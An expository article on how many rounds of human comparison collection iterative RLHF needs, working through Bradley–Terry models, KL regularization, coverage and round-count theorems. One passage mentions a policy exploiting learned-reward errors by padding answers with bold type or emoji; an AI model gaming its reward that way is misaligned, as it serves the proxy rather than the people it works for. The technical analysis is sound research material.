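# How many rounds of comparison collection iterative RLHF needs

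## Collecting human comparisons in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. From many such comparisons, a developer estimates a reward function that scores responses, then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the method as a tool for goals that are hard to specify directly, such as the tone and style of a helpful answer.

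In iterative RLHF, a developer collects human comparisons in several rounds instead of gathering them all before training begins. In each round, annotators compare responses from the current model, and the developer uses those comparisons to train the model for the next round. Each round takes time and money, so it matters how many a developer needs to come close to the best attainable model. The theorems on this question share a protocol, a statistical model of the annotator and a measure of closeness.

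### The protocol

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) models its protocol on the weekly cycles of deployed systems. The protocol starts from a reference policy π0, usually a model already trained by supervised fine-tuning on written answers. A policy is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability π(a|x) to every response a for each prompt x.

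1. The developer uses the data gathered so far to choose two sampling policies, and holds them fixed for the whole round.
2. The developer draws m prompts at random and samples one response to each prompt from each of the two policies.
3. Annotators mark the preferred response in each of the m pairs.
4. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and trains a new policy against it, or fits the new policy to the comparisons directly.
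5. The new policy enters the next round.

The sampling policies stay fixed during each round and all adaptation happens between rounds, so no comparison can depend on the label of another comparison in the same batch.

Xiong and colleagues allow the two sampling policies to differ, so that one generates the best responses the developer can currently obtain while the other explores. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) draw both responses from the latest trained policy (on-policy sampling). They also fit each new policy to the latest batch alone, whereas Xiong and colleagues reuse all earlier batches.

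With a single round, the protocol reduces to offline learning, because every comparison uses responses from policies chosen in advance and annotators never see what the trained model produces. At the other extreme, each round collects one comparison, so ten thousand comparisons require ten thousand updates to the reward model and the policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which each iteration draws one prompt, samples two answers from the current policy, adds one label to the dataset and refits both models.

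Researchers studied the middle ground between these extremes before they applied it to language models. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes which one wins. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) limits the number of batches and requires the learner to choose every comparison in a batch before seeing any of that batch's outcomes. When the options have a sufficiently consistent ordering, a number of batches logarithmic in the number of comparisons is enough to come within a logarithmic factor of the fully sequential guarantee. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) also aims for few adaptive rounds, but under a weaker assumption about the ordering.

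### What a round costs

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried collecting comparisons almost continuously in an early RLHF project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The policy kept training while labels arrived, and the team kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding with its labelling contractor. Training paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule. After the initial fit, the team retrained the reward model 19 more times. The system was slow to develop and hard to debug, since a fault in labelling, reward modelling or policy training would break the entire process. Quality control also suffered because, by the time the contractor identified a poor annotator, some of their labels could already have been used to train the reward model. The team concluded that batched collection was the right middle ground and planned to use it in later work.

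Collecting comparisons in batches also causes delays. Lambert describes vendors who schedule annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the data from early batches than from later ones while both sides settle the instructions. The buyer must also keep a model running for annotators to query and have training and evaluation ready when the data arrive, because data that do not fit the existing pipeline often go stale. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, also note that collecting human feedback while the model is changing is expensive.

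Much of this time and compute is needed again in each round, and the amount depends only weakly on the batch size. If another model supplied the labels, the developer would not have to wait for annotators but would still have to retrain the policy and sample from it again.

### A model of the annotator

Nearly all the theory assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. There is a true reward r*(x,a), and an annotator prefers response a₁ to response a₂ with probability

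P(a₁ beats a₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,a₁) − r*(x,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only reward differences.

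Real labels are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four candidate texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This noise may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every disagreement as random variation around one shared reward function, r*, and so leaves out annotators who consistently value different things. A guarantee based on the model covers how close a policy is to the best policy for r*, whether or not r* is a good reward function.

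The reward also needs some structure, because no dataset could cover every possible response separately. The usual assumption is linearity:

r*(x,a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,a)⟩.

Here φ(x,a) is a known vector of d features with length at most 1, and θ* is an unknown vector of d weights with length at most B. The last layer of a reward model for language similarly computes a linear function of the network's internal representation. In practice, training also changes that representation, while the linear theory holds it fixed.

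To estimate θ*, the developer uses maximum likelihood, choosing the weights θ under which the observed labels are most probable. If a⁺ denotes the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ the other, the fit maximizes

Σ log σ(⟨θ, φ(x,a⁺) − φ(x,a⁻)⟩)

over all comparisons, subject to the length bound B. Only feature differences enter the sum. A pair of responses with identical features therefore contributes nothing to the estimate, however many times annotators label it.

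### The objective and the distance from its optimum

A model that maximizes an estimated reward without restraint tends to exploit the errors in the estimate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold type or emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r*(x,a)] − τ·KL(π‖π0).

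The expectation is over random prompts and over responses sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) under π. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π0 rarely gives. τ sets the weight of the penalty.

This objective has a closed-form maximizer:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(r*(x,a)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small τ makes the factor steep, and π* then concentrates on the highest-reward responses that π0 can give at all. A large τ keeps π* close to π0.

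Suboptimality is the gap J(π*) − J(π), and it has a simple exact form. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives the reward, and substituting that reward into J gives the gap:

r*(x,a) = τ·log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + τ·log Z(x)

J(π) = E[τ·log(π*(a|x)/π(a|x)) + τ·log Z(x)] = τ·E[log Z(x)] − τ·KL(π‖π*)

J(π*) − J(π) = τ·KL(π‖π*)

The last line holds because the divergence of π* from itself is zero. The identity is a special case of a lemma that Xiong and colleagues prove for arbitrary reward estimates, and it lets us compare results stated in different units. Xiong and colleagues bound the gap in the objective, as do Zhao and colleagues. Kim and colleagues bound KL(π‖π*), and multiplying it by τ gives that gap. They also bound the error in a policy parameter, the reward weight vector divided by τ. In their setting the divergence is at most the square of that error, so a parameter error of e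 lowers the objective by at most τe².

The direct route in step 4 of the protocol also follows from the first of the three lines. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with τ·log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) and fits π itself. The Z(x) term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO is another form of the same maximum-likelihood problem and needs no separate reward model.

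The running example uses d = 10 features, a reward bound of B = 1, a KL coefficient of τ = 0.1 and a target suboptimality of ε = 0.01. Constants and logarithmic factors are ignored unless they matter. Xiong and colleagues use τ = 0.1 in all their experiments, and Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. A language model has far more than ten features, but using ten keeps the arithmetic readable.

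The target ε = 0.01 means, by the identity, that KL(π‖π*) is at most 0.1. A policy that meets this target can still place up to about 22% of its probability differently from π*, according to Pinsker's inequality, which uses the KL divergence to bound how much two distributions differ. A parameter error of about 0.3, in the units of Kim and colleagues, is small enough to meet the target.

### The curvature factor

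The probability that an annotator picks the better response is the sigmoid of the reward difference, and the sigmoid flattens as the difference grows. Raising the better response's lead from 1 to 1.1 moves its win rate from 73.1% to 75.0%, while raising the lead from 5 to 5.1 moves it only from 99.33% to 99.39%. Detecting the smaller change takes many more labels.

The slope of the sigmoid at a difference z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). When rewards lie in a range of width B, differences cannot exceed B, and the smallest slope is

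1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

The smallest slope is about 0.197 for B = 1 and about 0.0066 for B = 5, so the curvature factor, which is its inverse, is about 5.1 and 150 respectively. For a single pair of responses at the largest possible difference, the slope equals the Fisher information that one label carries about the difference, so the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the curvature factor. Estimating a difference near 5 therefore takes about 30 times as many labels as estimating a difference near 1.

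General bounds are often larger than this. The number of comparisons in Zhao and colleagues' bound includes a factor of e^B, which is 2.7 for B = 1 and 148 for B = 5. Xiong and colleagues' bound includes the square of the curvature factor, which is 26 for B = 1 and about 22,600 for B = 5. Kim and colleagues allow reward differences of up to 2B, since a weight vector of length B permits rewards from −B to B. Their factor is e^(4B), which is 55 for B = 1 and nearly 500 million for B = 5. These are worst-case guarantees, and the gaps between them reflect proof technique and assumptions as well as real difficulty. The running example uses B = 1 partly because it keeps the factor modest in every result.

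### Coverage

Flat preferences make a comparison less informative even when the developer has the right pair of responses. Often the sampling policy doesn't produce that pair.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal with reward 0 and a correct answer with reward 1. The reference policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.000045, or about once in 22,000 attempts. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy π* multiplies that probability by e^10, which is also about 22,000, so after normalization it gives the correct answer about half the time.

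If both responses in each comparison come from π0, only one comparison in about 11,000 contains both the refusal and the correct answer. The others contain two identical responses and give the developer no information. A batch of 1,000 comparisons has a 91% chance of containing no useful pair. In that case the developer has no reason to move from π0, which by the identity above falls short of the optimum by 0.069, almost seven times the target of the running example. If both responses came from π* instead, half of the comparisons would be useful, some 5,500 times as many.

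Coverage is how well data from one policy can be used to estimate the rewards of another policy's responses. The KL penalty limits how poor coverage can get. With rewards between 0 and B, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(B/τ), and the analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) builds on a similar bound. The limit is about 22,000 in the running example, but at τ = 0.01 it is e^100, which is too large to help in practice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites a result that the number of comparisons can grow exponentially in 1/τ when exploration relies only on the model's own randomness.

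A rare response can still be well covered. If the correct answer shares its features with common responses to other prompts, comparisons on those prompts help estimate the weights that determine its reward. Zhao and colleagues define coverage by how far two reward functions can differ on any one response when they nearly agree on typical responses from π0. The two-response example is hard because nothing else in the data helps estimate the missing answer's reward.

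A larger batch from π0 improves the odds of a useful pair only in proportion to its size. A new round can improve them more because it changes the sampling policy. Once a few useful pairs have raised the estimated reward of the correct answer, the next policy gives that answer more often, and the next batch contains more useful pairs.

### Rounds, batch size and total comparisons

A schedule that collects m comparisons in each of T rounds yields n = mT comparisons in total. Labelling cost increases with n and waiting time with T.

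At one round a week, collecting 10,000 comparisons takes ten weeks in rounds of 1,000 but about 19 years in rounds of ten. A theorem that lowers n may therefore be of little use if it requires an update after every label, and one with a small T may require batches too large for any budget. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches with over one million comparisons in total, an average of more than 70,000 per batch.

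A round is also different from a training step. In their offline experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues got good results with 5,000 human judgements of the original model's responses. They trained the policy on two million generated responses, keeping the reward model frozen. All of that training belongs to a single round because they collected no new human labels during it.

Results for sequential learning often bound regret, the suboptimality summed over all the policies that generated responses during collection. Regret matters when users receive those responses. If only annotators read them and the developer releases only the final model, the earlier policies can be poor as long as the final policy's suboptimality is small.

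### Notation

The main papers use overlapping letters for different quantities, so their bounds need converting before anyone can compare them.

| Quantity | Symbol | Xiong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | τ | η | 1/η | γ |
| Reward bound | B | B | B | γR, so R ≈ B/τ |
| Rounds | T | T | always two | K |
| Comparisons per round | m | m | m, then n | n_k |
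| Total comparisons | n | mT | m + n | sum of the n_k |
| Curvature factor | inverse of smallest slope | 1/γ | order e^B | order e^(2γR) |
| Meaning of ε | gap in J | gap in J | gap in Q, the same objective | error in policy parameter |

The letter η is the easiest to misread because the papers define it differently. A bound proportional to η increases with the KL penalty in Xiong and colleagues' notation but decreases with it in Zhao and colleagues' notation. Kim and colleagues use η for the factor by which the error falls from one round to the next. In the running example, η is 0.1 for Xiong and colleagues and 10 for Zhao and colleagues, while R = 10 for Kim and colleagues.

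## A round count that grows with the number of features

If the starting model rarely produces the responses that distinguish the optimal policy, a developer can search for them by sampling from a policy whose responses have uncertain reward estimates. Xiong and colleagues build their batch algorithm around such a policy. Their theorem sets the number of rounds T at about d·log T, where d is the number of features. For the running example, which has ten features, T is 36.

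### The main policy and the exploring policy

The two sampling policies are the main policy, which is the developer's best guess so far, and the exploring policy. Xiong and colleagues call them the main agent and the enhancer. Only main policies are candidates for release, so the exploring policy can give bad answers as long as annotators learn something from them.

Let φ(x,π) be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives to prompt x. The difference φ(x,π¹) − φ(x,π²) is then the direction in feature space along which two policies differ on that prompt. The algorithm records the directions that past comparisons have covered in a d×d matrix,

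Σ_t = λI + (1/m)·Σ (φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²))(φ(x,a¹) − φ(x,a²))ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all comparisons from rounds before t, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The uncertainty of a direction z is

u_t(z) = √(zᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ z).

It is small when many earlier comparisons differed along z. When none did, it equals the length of z divided by √λ, which is large because λ is small.

Round t then has four steps.

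1. The developer fits the reward weights θ_t to all earlier comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. The main policy π¹_t is the optimal policy for the fitted reward.
3. The developer draws m prompts. The exploring policy π²_t is the policy π with the largest average of u_t(φ(x,π) − φ(x,π¹_t)) over those prompts, among policies that satisfy τ·KL(π‖π¹_t) ≤ β·u_t(φ(x,π) − φ(x,π¹_t)) on average.
4. Each policy gives one response to each prompt, and annotators label the m pairs.

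After T rounds the developer uses a validation set to choose the best of the T main policies.

In step 3, β bounds the error of the reward fit per unit of uncertainty. The left side of the limit is the KL penalty for moving away from the main policy π¹_t, and the right side is the largest possible error in the fitted reward for that move. The limit therefore rules out policies that differ from π¹_t by more than the remaining uncertainty allows.

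With high probability, the limit doesn't rule out the optimal policy. Xiong and colleagues show that the gap J(π*) − J(π¹_t) equals the error in the fitted reward difference between the two policies, minus τ·KL(π*‖π¹_t). The gap can't be negative, so τ·KL(π*‖π¹_t) is at most the error, which is at most β times the uncertainty. The limit tightens as the fit improves, which draws the exploring policy towards π* in later rounds.

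### What the theorem guarantees

Write κ for the curvature factor. The theorem for this algorithm sets

m = d·κ²/ε² comparisons per round,

T = the smallest n with n ≥ d·log n.

With high probability, at least one of the T main policies then has suboptimality of order ε. The total number of comparisons is of order d²κ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

In the running example κ² is about 26, so each round needs 2.6 million comparisons and 36 rounds need 93 million, whereas the whole Llama 2 project collected about 1.4 million. The calculation drops the theorem's unspecified constants and uses a worst-case bound, so it is more useful for seeing how the requirement scales than for planning how many comparisons to collect. Halving ε quadruples the batch. Raising the reward bound from 1 to 5 makes each batch about 870 times larger but doesn't change T, and the KL coefficient τ affects neither batch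 size nor T.

The rounds alone take a long time when d is large. At one round a week, 36 rounds take about eight months. The same formula gives 648 rounds for 100 features, or more than 12 years, and about 9,100 rounds for 1,000 features.

Still, collecting labels in batches requires far fewer updates than updating after every label. Xiong and colleagues also analyse the algorithm with m = 1 and show that its regret over n comparisons is at most of order dκ√n. Dividing by n shows that the average suboptimality falls to ε after about d²κ²/ε² comparisons, which is the batch total without its logarithmic factor. With one update per comparison, the running example needs 26 million updates. The batch version needs only a few dozen, but it needs a few times as many labels.

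### Why the count follows the number of features

The proof begins with the error of the reward fit. For every direction z, with high probability,

|⟨θ_t − θ*, z⟩| ≤ C·√(κ²(d + log(T/δ))/m + λB²)·u_t(z),

where C is a constant and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The theorem chooses λ so that the two terms under the root are of similar size, and it chooses m so that the root is of order ε, ignoring logarithms. The fitted reward is then wrong by at most about ε for each unit of uncertainty. A larger batch reduces the error per unit, but the proof still has to show that the uncertainty itself comes down to about 1 in some round.

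The relevant uncertainty concerns the difference between the main policy and π*, which the developer doesn't know. The exploring policy gets around this problem:

J(π*) − J(π¹_t) ≤ E[⟨θ_t − θ*, φ(x,π¹_t) − φ(x,π*)⟩]

≲ ε·E[u_t(φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π¹_t))]

≲ ε·E[u_t(φ(x,π²_t) − φ(x,π¹_t))].

The first line drops the term −τ·KL(π*‖π¹_t), which this proof never uses. The second line applies the error bound. The third line holds because π* was one of the candidates in step 3 and the exploring policy has the largest uncertainty among them. Moving between the sampled prompts and the full prompt distribution adds small corrections and a constant factor.

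The last line involves only policies the developer has sampled from. If their difference is very uncertain in round t, the new batch of comparisons between them reduces that uncertainty for later rounds.

The determinant of Σ_t measures how much of this reduction is possible. Let ψ_t be the average uncertainty E[u_t(φ(x,π²_t) − φ(x,π¹_t))], computed with the expected version of the matrix. Adding the batch from round t multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + ψ_t². Feature differences have length at most 2, so T rounds add at most 4T to the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, and the determinant is largest when that amount is spread evenly over the d directions. Hence

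Σ log(1 + ψ_t²) ≤ d·log(1 + 4T/(λd)),

where the sum runs over the T rounds. This is the elliptical potential bound, a standard tool for linear bandits.

At least one of the T terms on the left is no larger than their average. In that round, which we can call t₀,

log(1 + ψ²) ≤ (d/T)·log(1 + 4T/(λd)).

Once T exceeds d by a large enough logarithmic factor, the right side is at most 1. The uncertainty ψ in round t₀ is then at most about 1.3, and the main policy of that round has suboptimality of order ε.

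To see where d comes from, suppose each of ten features scores one trait of a response, such as length or tone, and the two policies in any round differ in only one trait. Each batch then gives information about only one weight, however many comparisons it contains. After nine rounds, the tenth weight can still be unknown, and the optimal policy may depend on it.

The factor 1 + ψ_t² is exact only if all the comparisons in a batch differ along a single direction, and the proof allows for this unfavourable case in every round. In practice, prompts and responses vary, so one batch can cover many directions. The determinant then grows faster than the proof assumes, and the uncertainty can fall in fewer rounds.

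### Checking the number of rounds

The theorem's definition of T needs a correction. It sets T to the smallest positive integer n with n ≥ d·log n, which is always 1 because log 1 = 0. With T = 1, the only main policy comes from a fit to no data. The intended value must be the larger crossing, beyond which n stays above d·log n. This is 36 for d = 10 and 648 for d = 100, the values used above.

The larger crossing is also too small when ε is small. Xiong and colleagues set λ in proportion to dκ²·log(T/δ)/(mB²). Substituting their batch size gives

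λ = ε²·log(T/δ)/B²,

so the right side of the potential bound contains the term 2d·log(1/ε). The theorem doesn't mention this dependence, but it follows directly from the authors' own settings. For the average to be at most 1, the number of rounds has to be of order d·log(1/ε) as well as d·log T.

The extra logarithm arises because the same direction can count as uncertain in more than one round. Before any data arrive, the matrix has only λ in each direction, so a batch in which the two policies differ slightly can reduce the uncertainty and still leave it high. Each time ψ_t exceeds 1, the determinant at least doubles, and a smaller λ allows more doublings.

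The following table applies the bound to the running example, with δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant in λ set to 1.

| Target ε | Bound on ψ with 36 rounds | Rounds needed to bring the bound down to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 110 |
| 0.001 | 7.5 | 159 |
| 0.0001 | 14.4 | 208 |

With 36 rounds, the bound on ψ nearly doubles each time the target becomes ten times stricter. That growth is a power of 1/ε, so if T depends only on d, the theorem's allowance for logarithmic factors doesn't cover it. Adding about 50 rounds for each tenfold tightening of the target fixes the statement. For ε = 0.01, the running example needs about 110 rounds (roughly two years of weekly batches) instead of 36, and its total rises to about 285 million comparisons.

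Larger batches can only partly make up for missing rounds. A larger m reduces the error per unit of uncertainty, but it also comes with a smaller λ, which raises the bound on ψ. Together, they make the square of the suboptimality bound proportional to m^(d/T − 1). With T = 2d, or 20 rounds in the example, the batch has to grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². With T ≤ d, the bound doesn't shrink as m grows, and no other choice of λ brings it below a fixed multiple of B. The proof therefore gives no useful guarantee for ten rounds or fewer in the example, even with unlimited labels. Another algorithm, or a better analysis of this one, might still give one.

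### Finding the good round

The theorem guarantees that a good main policy appears in some round t₀, but it doesn't identify the round, which need not be the last. A late refit can move the main policy in a direction that earlier batches barely covered, so uncertainty can jump even after a period of little change.

Xiong and colleagues use a validation set to choose among the policies and don't include its labels in the total. Telling the policies apart at the target accuracy would take many labels. Near equality, a reward lead of 0.01 moves a win rate from 50% to 50.25%, and measuring a win rate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes 40,000 comparisons. For 36 policies, that is about 1.4 million comparisons, which is still fewer than in one of the theorem's batches. Using the training loss on held-out comparisons needs fewer labels but is unreliable. When Xiong and colleagues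 trained models with DPO, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was typically not the one with the highest reward.

In the linear model, the developer can use a bound from the proof to choose a main policy without validation labels. The developer computes the average uncertainty in step 3, before annotators see the batch, and each main policy's suboptimality is at most about ε times that number. The main policy from the round with the smallest uncertainty therefore has the same guarantee as the one from t₀. The developer could also stop as soon as the uncertainty falls below the level the proof requires, so T is an upper limit, and easier problems may need fewer rounds.

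### Starting from an existing dataset

Many projects begin with existing comparisons. The Llama 2 project started with about 1.5 million open-source pairs, roughly as many as it later collected. For this case, Xiong and colleagues give a second version of the algorithm that replaces the exploring policy with a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually π0. Each new pair contains one response from the main policy and one from π_ref, so the developer no longer has to search for the most uncertain policy.

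The analysis compares both π* and the main policy with π_ref. The online comparisons directly cover the difference between the main policy and π_ref, since they are comparisons between those two policies. The averaging argument applies to this part as before and adds an error of order √(dκ²/m). The difference between π* and π_ref has to come from the offline data. The theorem assumes that

‖E[φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_ref)]‖ ≤ C_cov/(mT)^(1−α),

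where the norm is the uncertainty under the offline data, computed without the division by m. C_cov is a coverage constant and α is a number between 0 and 1. The assumption concerns one average direction, from π_ref to π*, and so is much weaker than requiring the dataset to cover the whole feature space. It does the work that the exploring policy did in the first version.

When the offline dataset is about as large as the online total, α is close to 1/2, and the number of online comparisons is of order

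(d² + d·C_cov²)·κ²/ε².

One displayed form of the theorem has d² instead of d under the root in the online error, which would raise the first term of this total to d³. The proof and the paper's total both support d. A smaller offline dataset weakens the result. If its size is only about the square root of the number of online comparisons, α is near 3/4 and the coverage part of the bound shrinks only as one over the fourth root of mT.

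The number of rounds follows the same formula as before, so good offline data remove the need to search for an exploring policy but do not reduce T. The worst-case bound gives no reason to collect online data at all. Xiong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for purely offline learning, which needs no new rounds. The developer subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward before optimizing the policy. Under the same coverage assumption, this method's error is of the same order as the coverage part of the online bound, without that bound's second part.

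The argument for new data depends on coverage that this final bound leaves out. As the main policy approaches π*, comparisons between it and π_ref increasingly cover the direction from π_ref to π*. An earlier form of the theorem includes these comparisons in the matrix, so its coverage term can be much smaller than with offline data alone. The authors expect this improvement in many typical cases but don't prove how quickly it happens.

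### Preferences without a reward function

Both versions rely on the Bradley–Terry model, under which annotators who usually prefer A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. The combined preferences of a varied group can break this rule. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) drops the reward function and assumes only that some unknown function P*(x,a¹,a²) gives the probability that a¹ beats a².

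Without a reward there may be no single best response, so Ye and colleagues instead aim for the equilibrium policy of a game between two policies. The first maximizes its win rate against the second, and both incur a KL penalty for moving away from π0. Here ε measures how far a policy's score can fall below the equilibrium value against its strongest opponent, not suboptimality in J. When the penalty is negligible, a policy with error ε wins at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of comparisons against any other policy.

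Most of the scheme stays the same. The main policy is the equilibrium for the fitted preference function, and the exploring policy maximizes uncertainty relative to the main policy. The final guarantee is again for some round t₀, which is found using a validation set.

The uncertainty measure has to change because there is no feature matrix. For each candidate preference function, Ye and colleagues compare its disagreement with the current fit on a new pair of policies to its disagreement on the data so far, and they define the uncertainty as the largest such ratio. They then square it, cap it at 1 and add it up over the rounds. The largest possible sum, called the eluder coefficient, replaces d·log(1 + 4T/(λd)). It limits how often new data can be surprising given the data already collected.

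The number of rounds is the smallest n that is at least twice the eluder coefficient for n rounds. This number is normally greater than 1, because the first round normally adds 1 to the coefficient, so n = 1 would require 1 ≥ 2. It also depends on ε, because the coefficient depends explicitly on λ, which the theorem sets to ε²/9.

For a linear Bradley–Terry reward, Ye and colleagues bound their uncertainty measure by 1 + e^B times the uncertainty in feature space. Squaring and summing this bound gives a round count that is again of order d times a logarithm, but multiplied by (1 + e^B)². That factor is about 14 for B = 1 and 22,000 for B = 5, so flat preferences increase the number of rounds in this bound as well as the size of each batch.

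The batches are also larger. Their size is

m = 18·T·log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε²,

where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference functions. The extra factor T appears because the proof bounds the fitting error separately for each round and adds the bounds, whereas Xiong and colleagues bound the error on the pooled data once. For a linear model log|𝒫| is itself of order d after discretization, which brings the total to about d³/ε² before curvature and logarithms. That is a factor of d more than in the reward-based theorem. Some of the difference may come from the method of proof.

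In the main version of this algorithm, the exploring policy can be any policy. A variant restores a KL limit, and its exploring policy then approaches the equilibrium too, but only to within an error of order √ε. This result also needs a bound on how far any policy's log-probabilities can move from those of π0.

### Uncertainty in a neural network

In the linear model, computing the uncertainty of a direction takes one matrix inverse. For a neural network, this uncertainty has no closed form, as both Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Training changes the features, so a matrix built from old feature differences doesn't show how far two networks that both fit the data well could disagree about a new response. Even with a usable formula, the developer would have to search the space of language models for the most uncertain policy.

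Developers use substitutes instead, such as training several reward models and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues describe a version with five models that subtracts the variance of their scores from the average, which discourages a policy from exploiting errors in any one model. To explore, developers would need to favor responses with high variance, which would require running all five models on every candidate response.

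Other methods create a second policy without estimating uncertainty. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic paired models from different stages of the same training run in its work on Claude, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Both papers favour best-of-n sampling, in which the main policy generates n responses to a prompt and a learned model picks the best one as the exploring policy's response. The exploring policy's KL divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8, so the two policies stay fairly close.

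The proof requires an exploring policy that is at least as uncertain as π*, relative to the main policy. Best-of-n sampling doesn't ensure this, because it chooses responses that the fitted model already scores highly, and the model may be quite certain about those. If the main policy almost never produces the important responses, eight samples are also unlikely to include one. The guarantee on the number of rounds therefore doesn't extend to the version developers can run on a language model.

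## Why KL regularization lowers the number of comparisons needed

In the batch theorem of Xiong and colleagues, halving the target ε quadruples the number of comparisons, and the KL coefficient τ makes no difference. Zhao and colleagues show that the KL penalty greatly reduces the harm that small reward errors do. When ε is small, the number of comparisons grows as 1/(τε) instead of 1/ε², so halving ε only doubles it.

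### The older bound

Suppose the developer estimates a reward r̂ and trains the policy π̂ that is optimal for it. Write Δ(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − r*(x,a) for the reward error. The identity that Xiong and colleagues use to limit their exploring policy is then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] − τ·KL(π*‖π̂).

The first two terms measure how much more the estimate overstates the value of π̂ than that of π*. The last term arises because π̂ maximizes the estimated objective, so π* scores τ·KL(π*‖π̂) lower on it.

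Earlier analyses, as Zhao and colleagues review them, drop the last term and bound the other two by absolute errors:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂|Δ| + E_π*|Δ| ≤ 2C·√(E_π0[Δ²]).

Here C is the largest factor by which any policy can raise a response's probability above its probability under π0. The mean squared error falls as 1/n with n labels, so its square root falls as 1/√n. Reaching ε therefore takes about C²/ε² labels.

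Dropping the KL term does little harm by itself. The left side of the exact formula equals τ·KL(π̂‖π*), so

E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = τ·KL(π̂‖π*) + τ·KL(π*‖π̂).

When two policies are close, the two divergences are almost equal, and the bound without the KL term is about twice the true loss. Most of the looseness comes from the absolute values. When π̂ is close to π*, the two averages of Δ nearly cancel, but this cancellation is lost in a sum of absolute errors.

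### A bound in the squared error

To use the cancellation, move gradually from the true reward to the estimate. Let r_s = r* + sΔ, and let π_s be the optimal policy for r_s. At s = 0 this is π*, and at s = 1 it is π̂. Write L(s) for the suboptimality of π_s. Since L(s) = τ·KL(π_s‖π*), the formula for an optimal policy gives

L(s) = s·E_{π_s}[Δ] − τ·E[log(Z_s/Z_0)],

where Z_s is the normalizing constant of π_s. Two derivatives are needed:

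d/ds τ·E[log Z_s] = E_{π_s}[Δ]

d/ds E_{π_s}[Δ] = (1/τ)·Var_{π_s}(Δ)

Var is the variance of Δ over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. When we differentiate L(s), the two terms in E_{π_s}[Δ] cancel, which leaves

L′(s) = (s/τ)·Var_{π_s}(Δ).

L(0) is zero, and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is 1/2. So for some s between 0 and 1,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/(2τ))·Var_{π_s}(Δ) ≤ (1/(2τ))·E_{π_s}[Δ²].

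Zhao and colleagues use the mean value theorem to prove this bound with 1/τ in place of 1/(2τ). The equality in their lemma omits a factor between 0 and 1 that appears in the proof, but the inequality holds either way.

The variance is a suitable measure of error in the reward estimate when the data are comparisons. If the estimate is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, comparisons can't reveal the error, but its variance is zero and it doesn't make the policy worse.

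The loss has no linear part because, at π*, moving a little probability from one response to another changes the average reward and the KL penalty by equal amounts, so a small mistake causes almost no loss. Suppose π0 gives two responses equally often, one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, and τ = 0.1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time. If the developer overestimates the difference as 0.2, the trained policy gives it 88% of the time. The average reward rises by 0.015 and the penalty by 0.022, for a net loss of about 0.007.

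### An example with two responses

The arithmetic is simplest when the two responses are equally good. τ is still 0.1 and π0 gives each response half the time, so π* = π0. The estimate wrongly rates one response higher.

| Error in the lead | Probability of the overrated response | Actual loss | Bound without the KL term | Bound from absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 0.0328 | 0.0762 | 0.2 |
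| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.0111 | 0.0231 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 62.2% | 0.0030 | 0.0061 | 0.05 |
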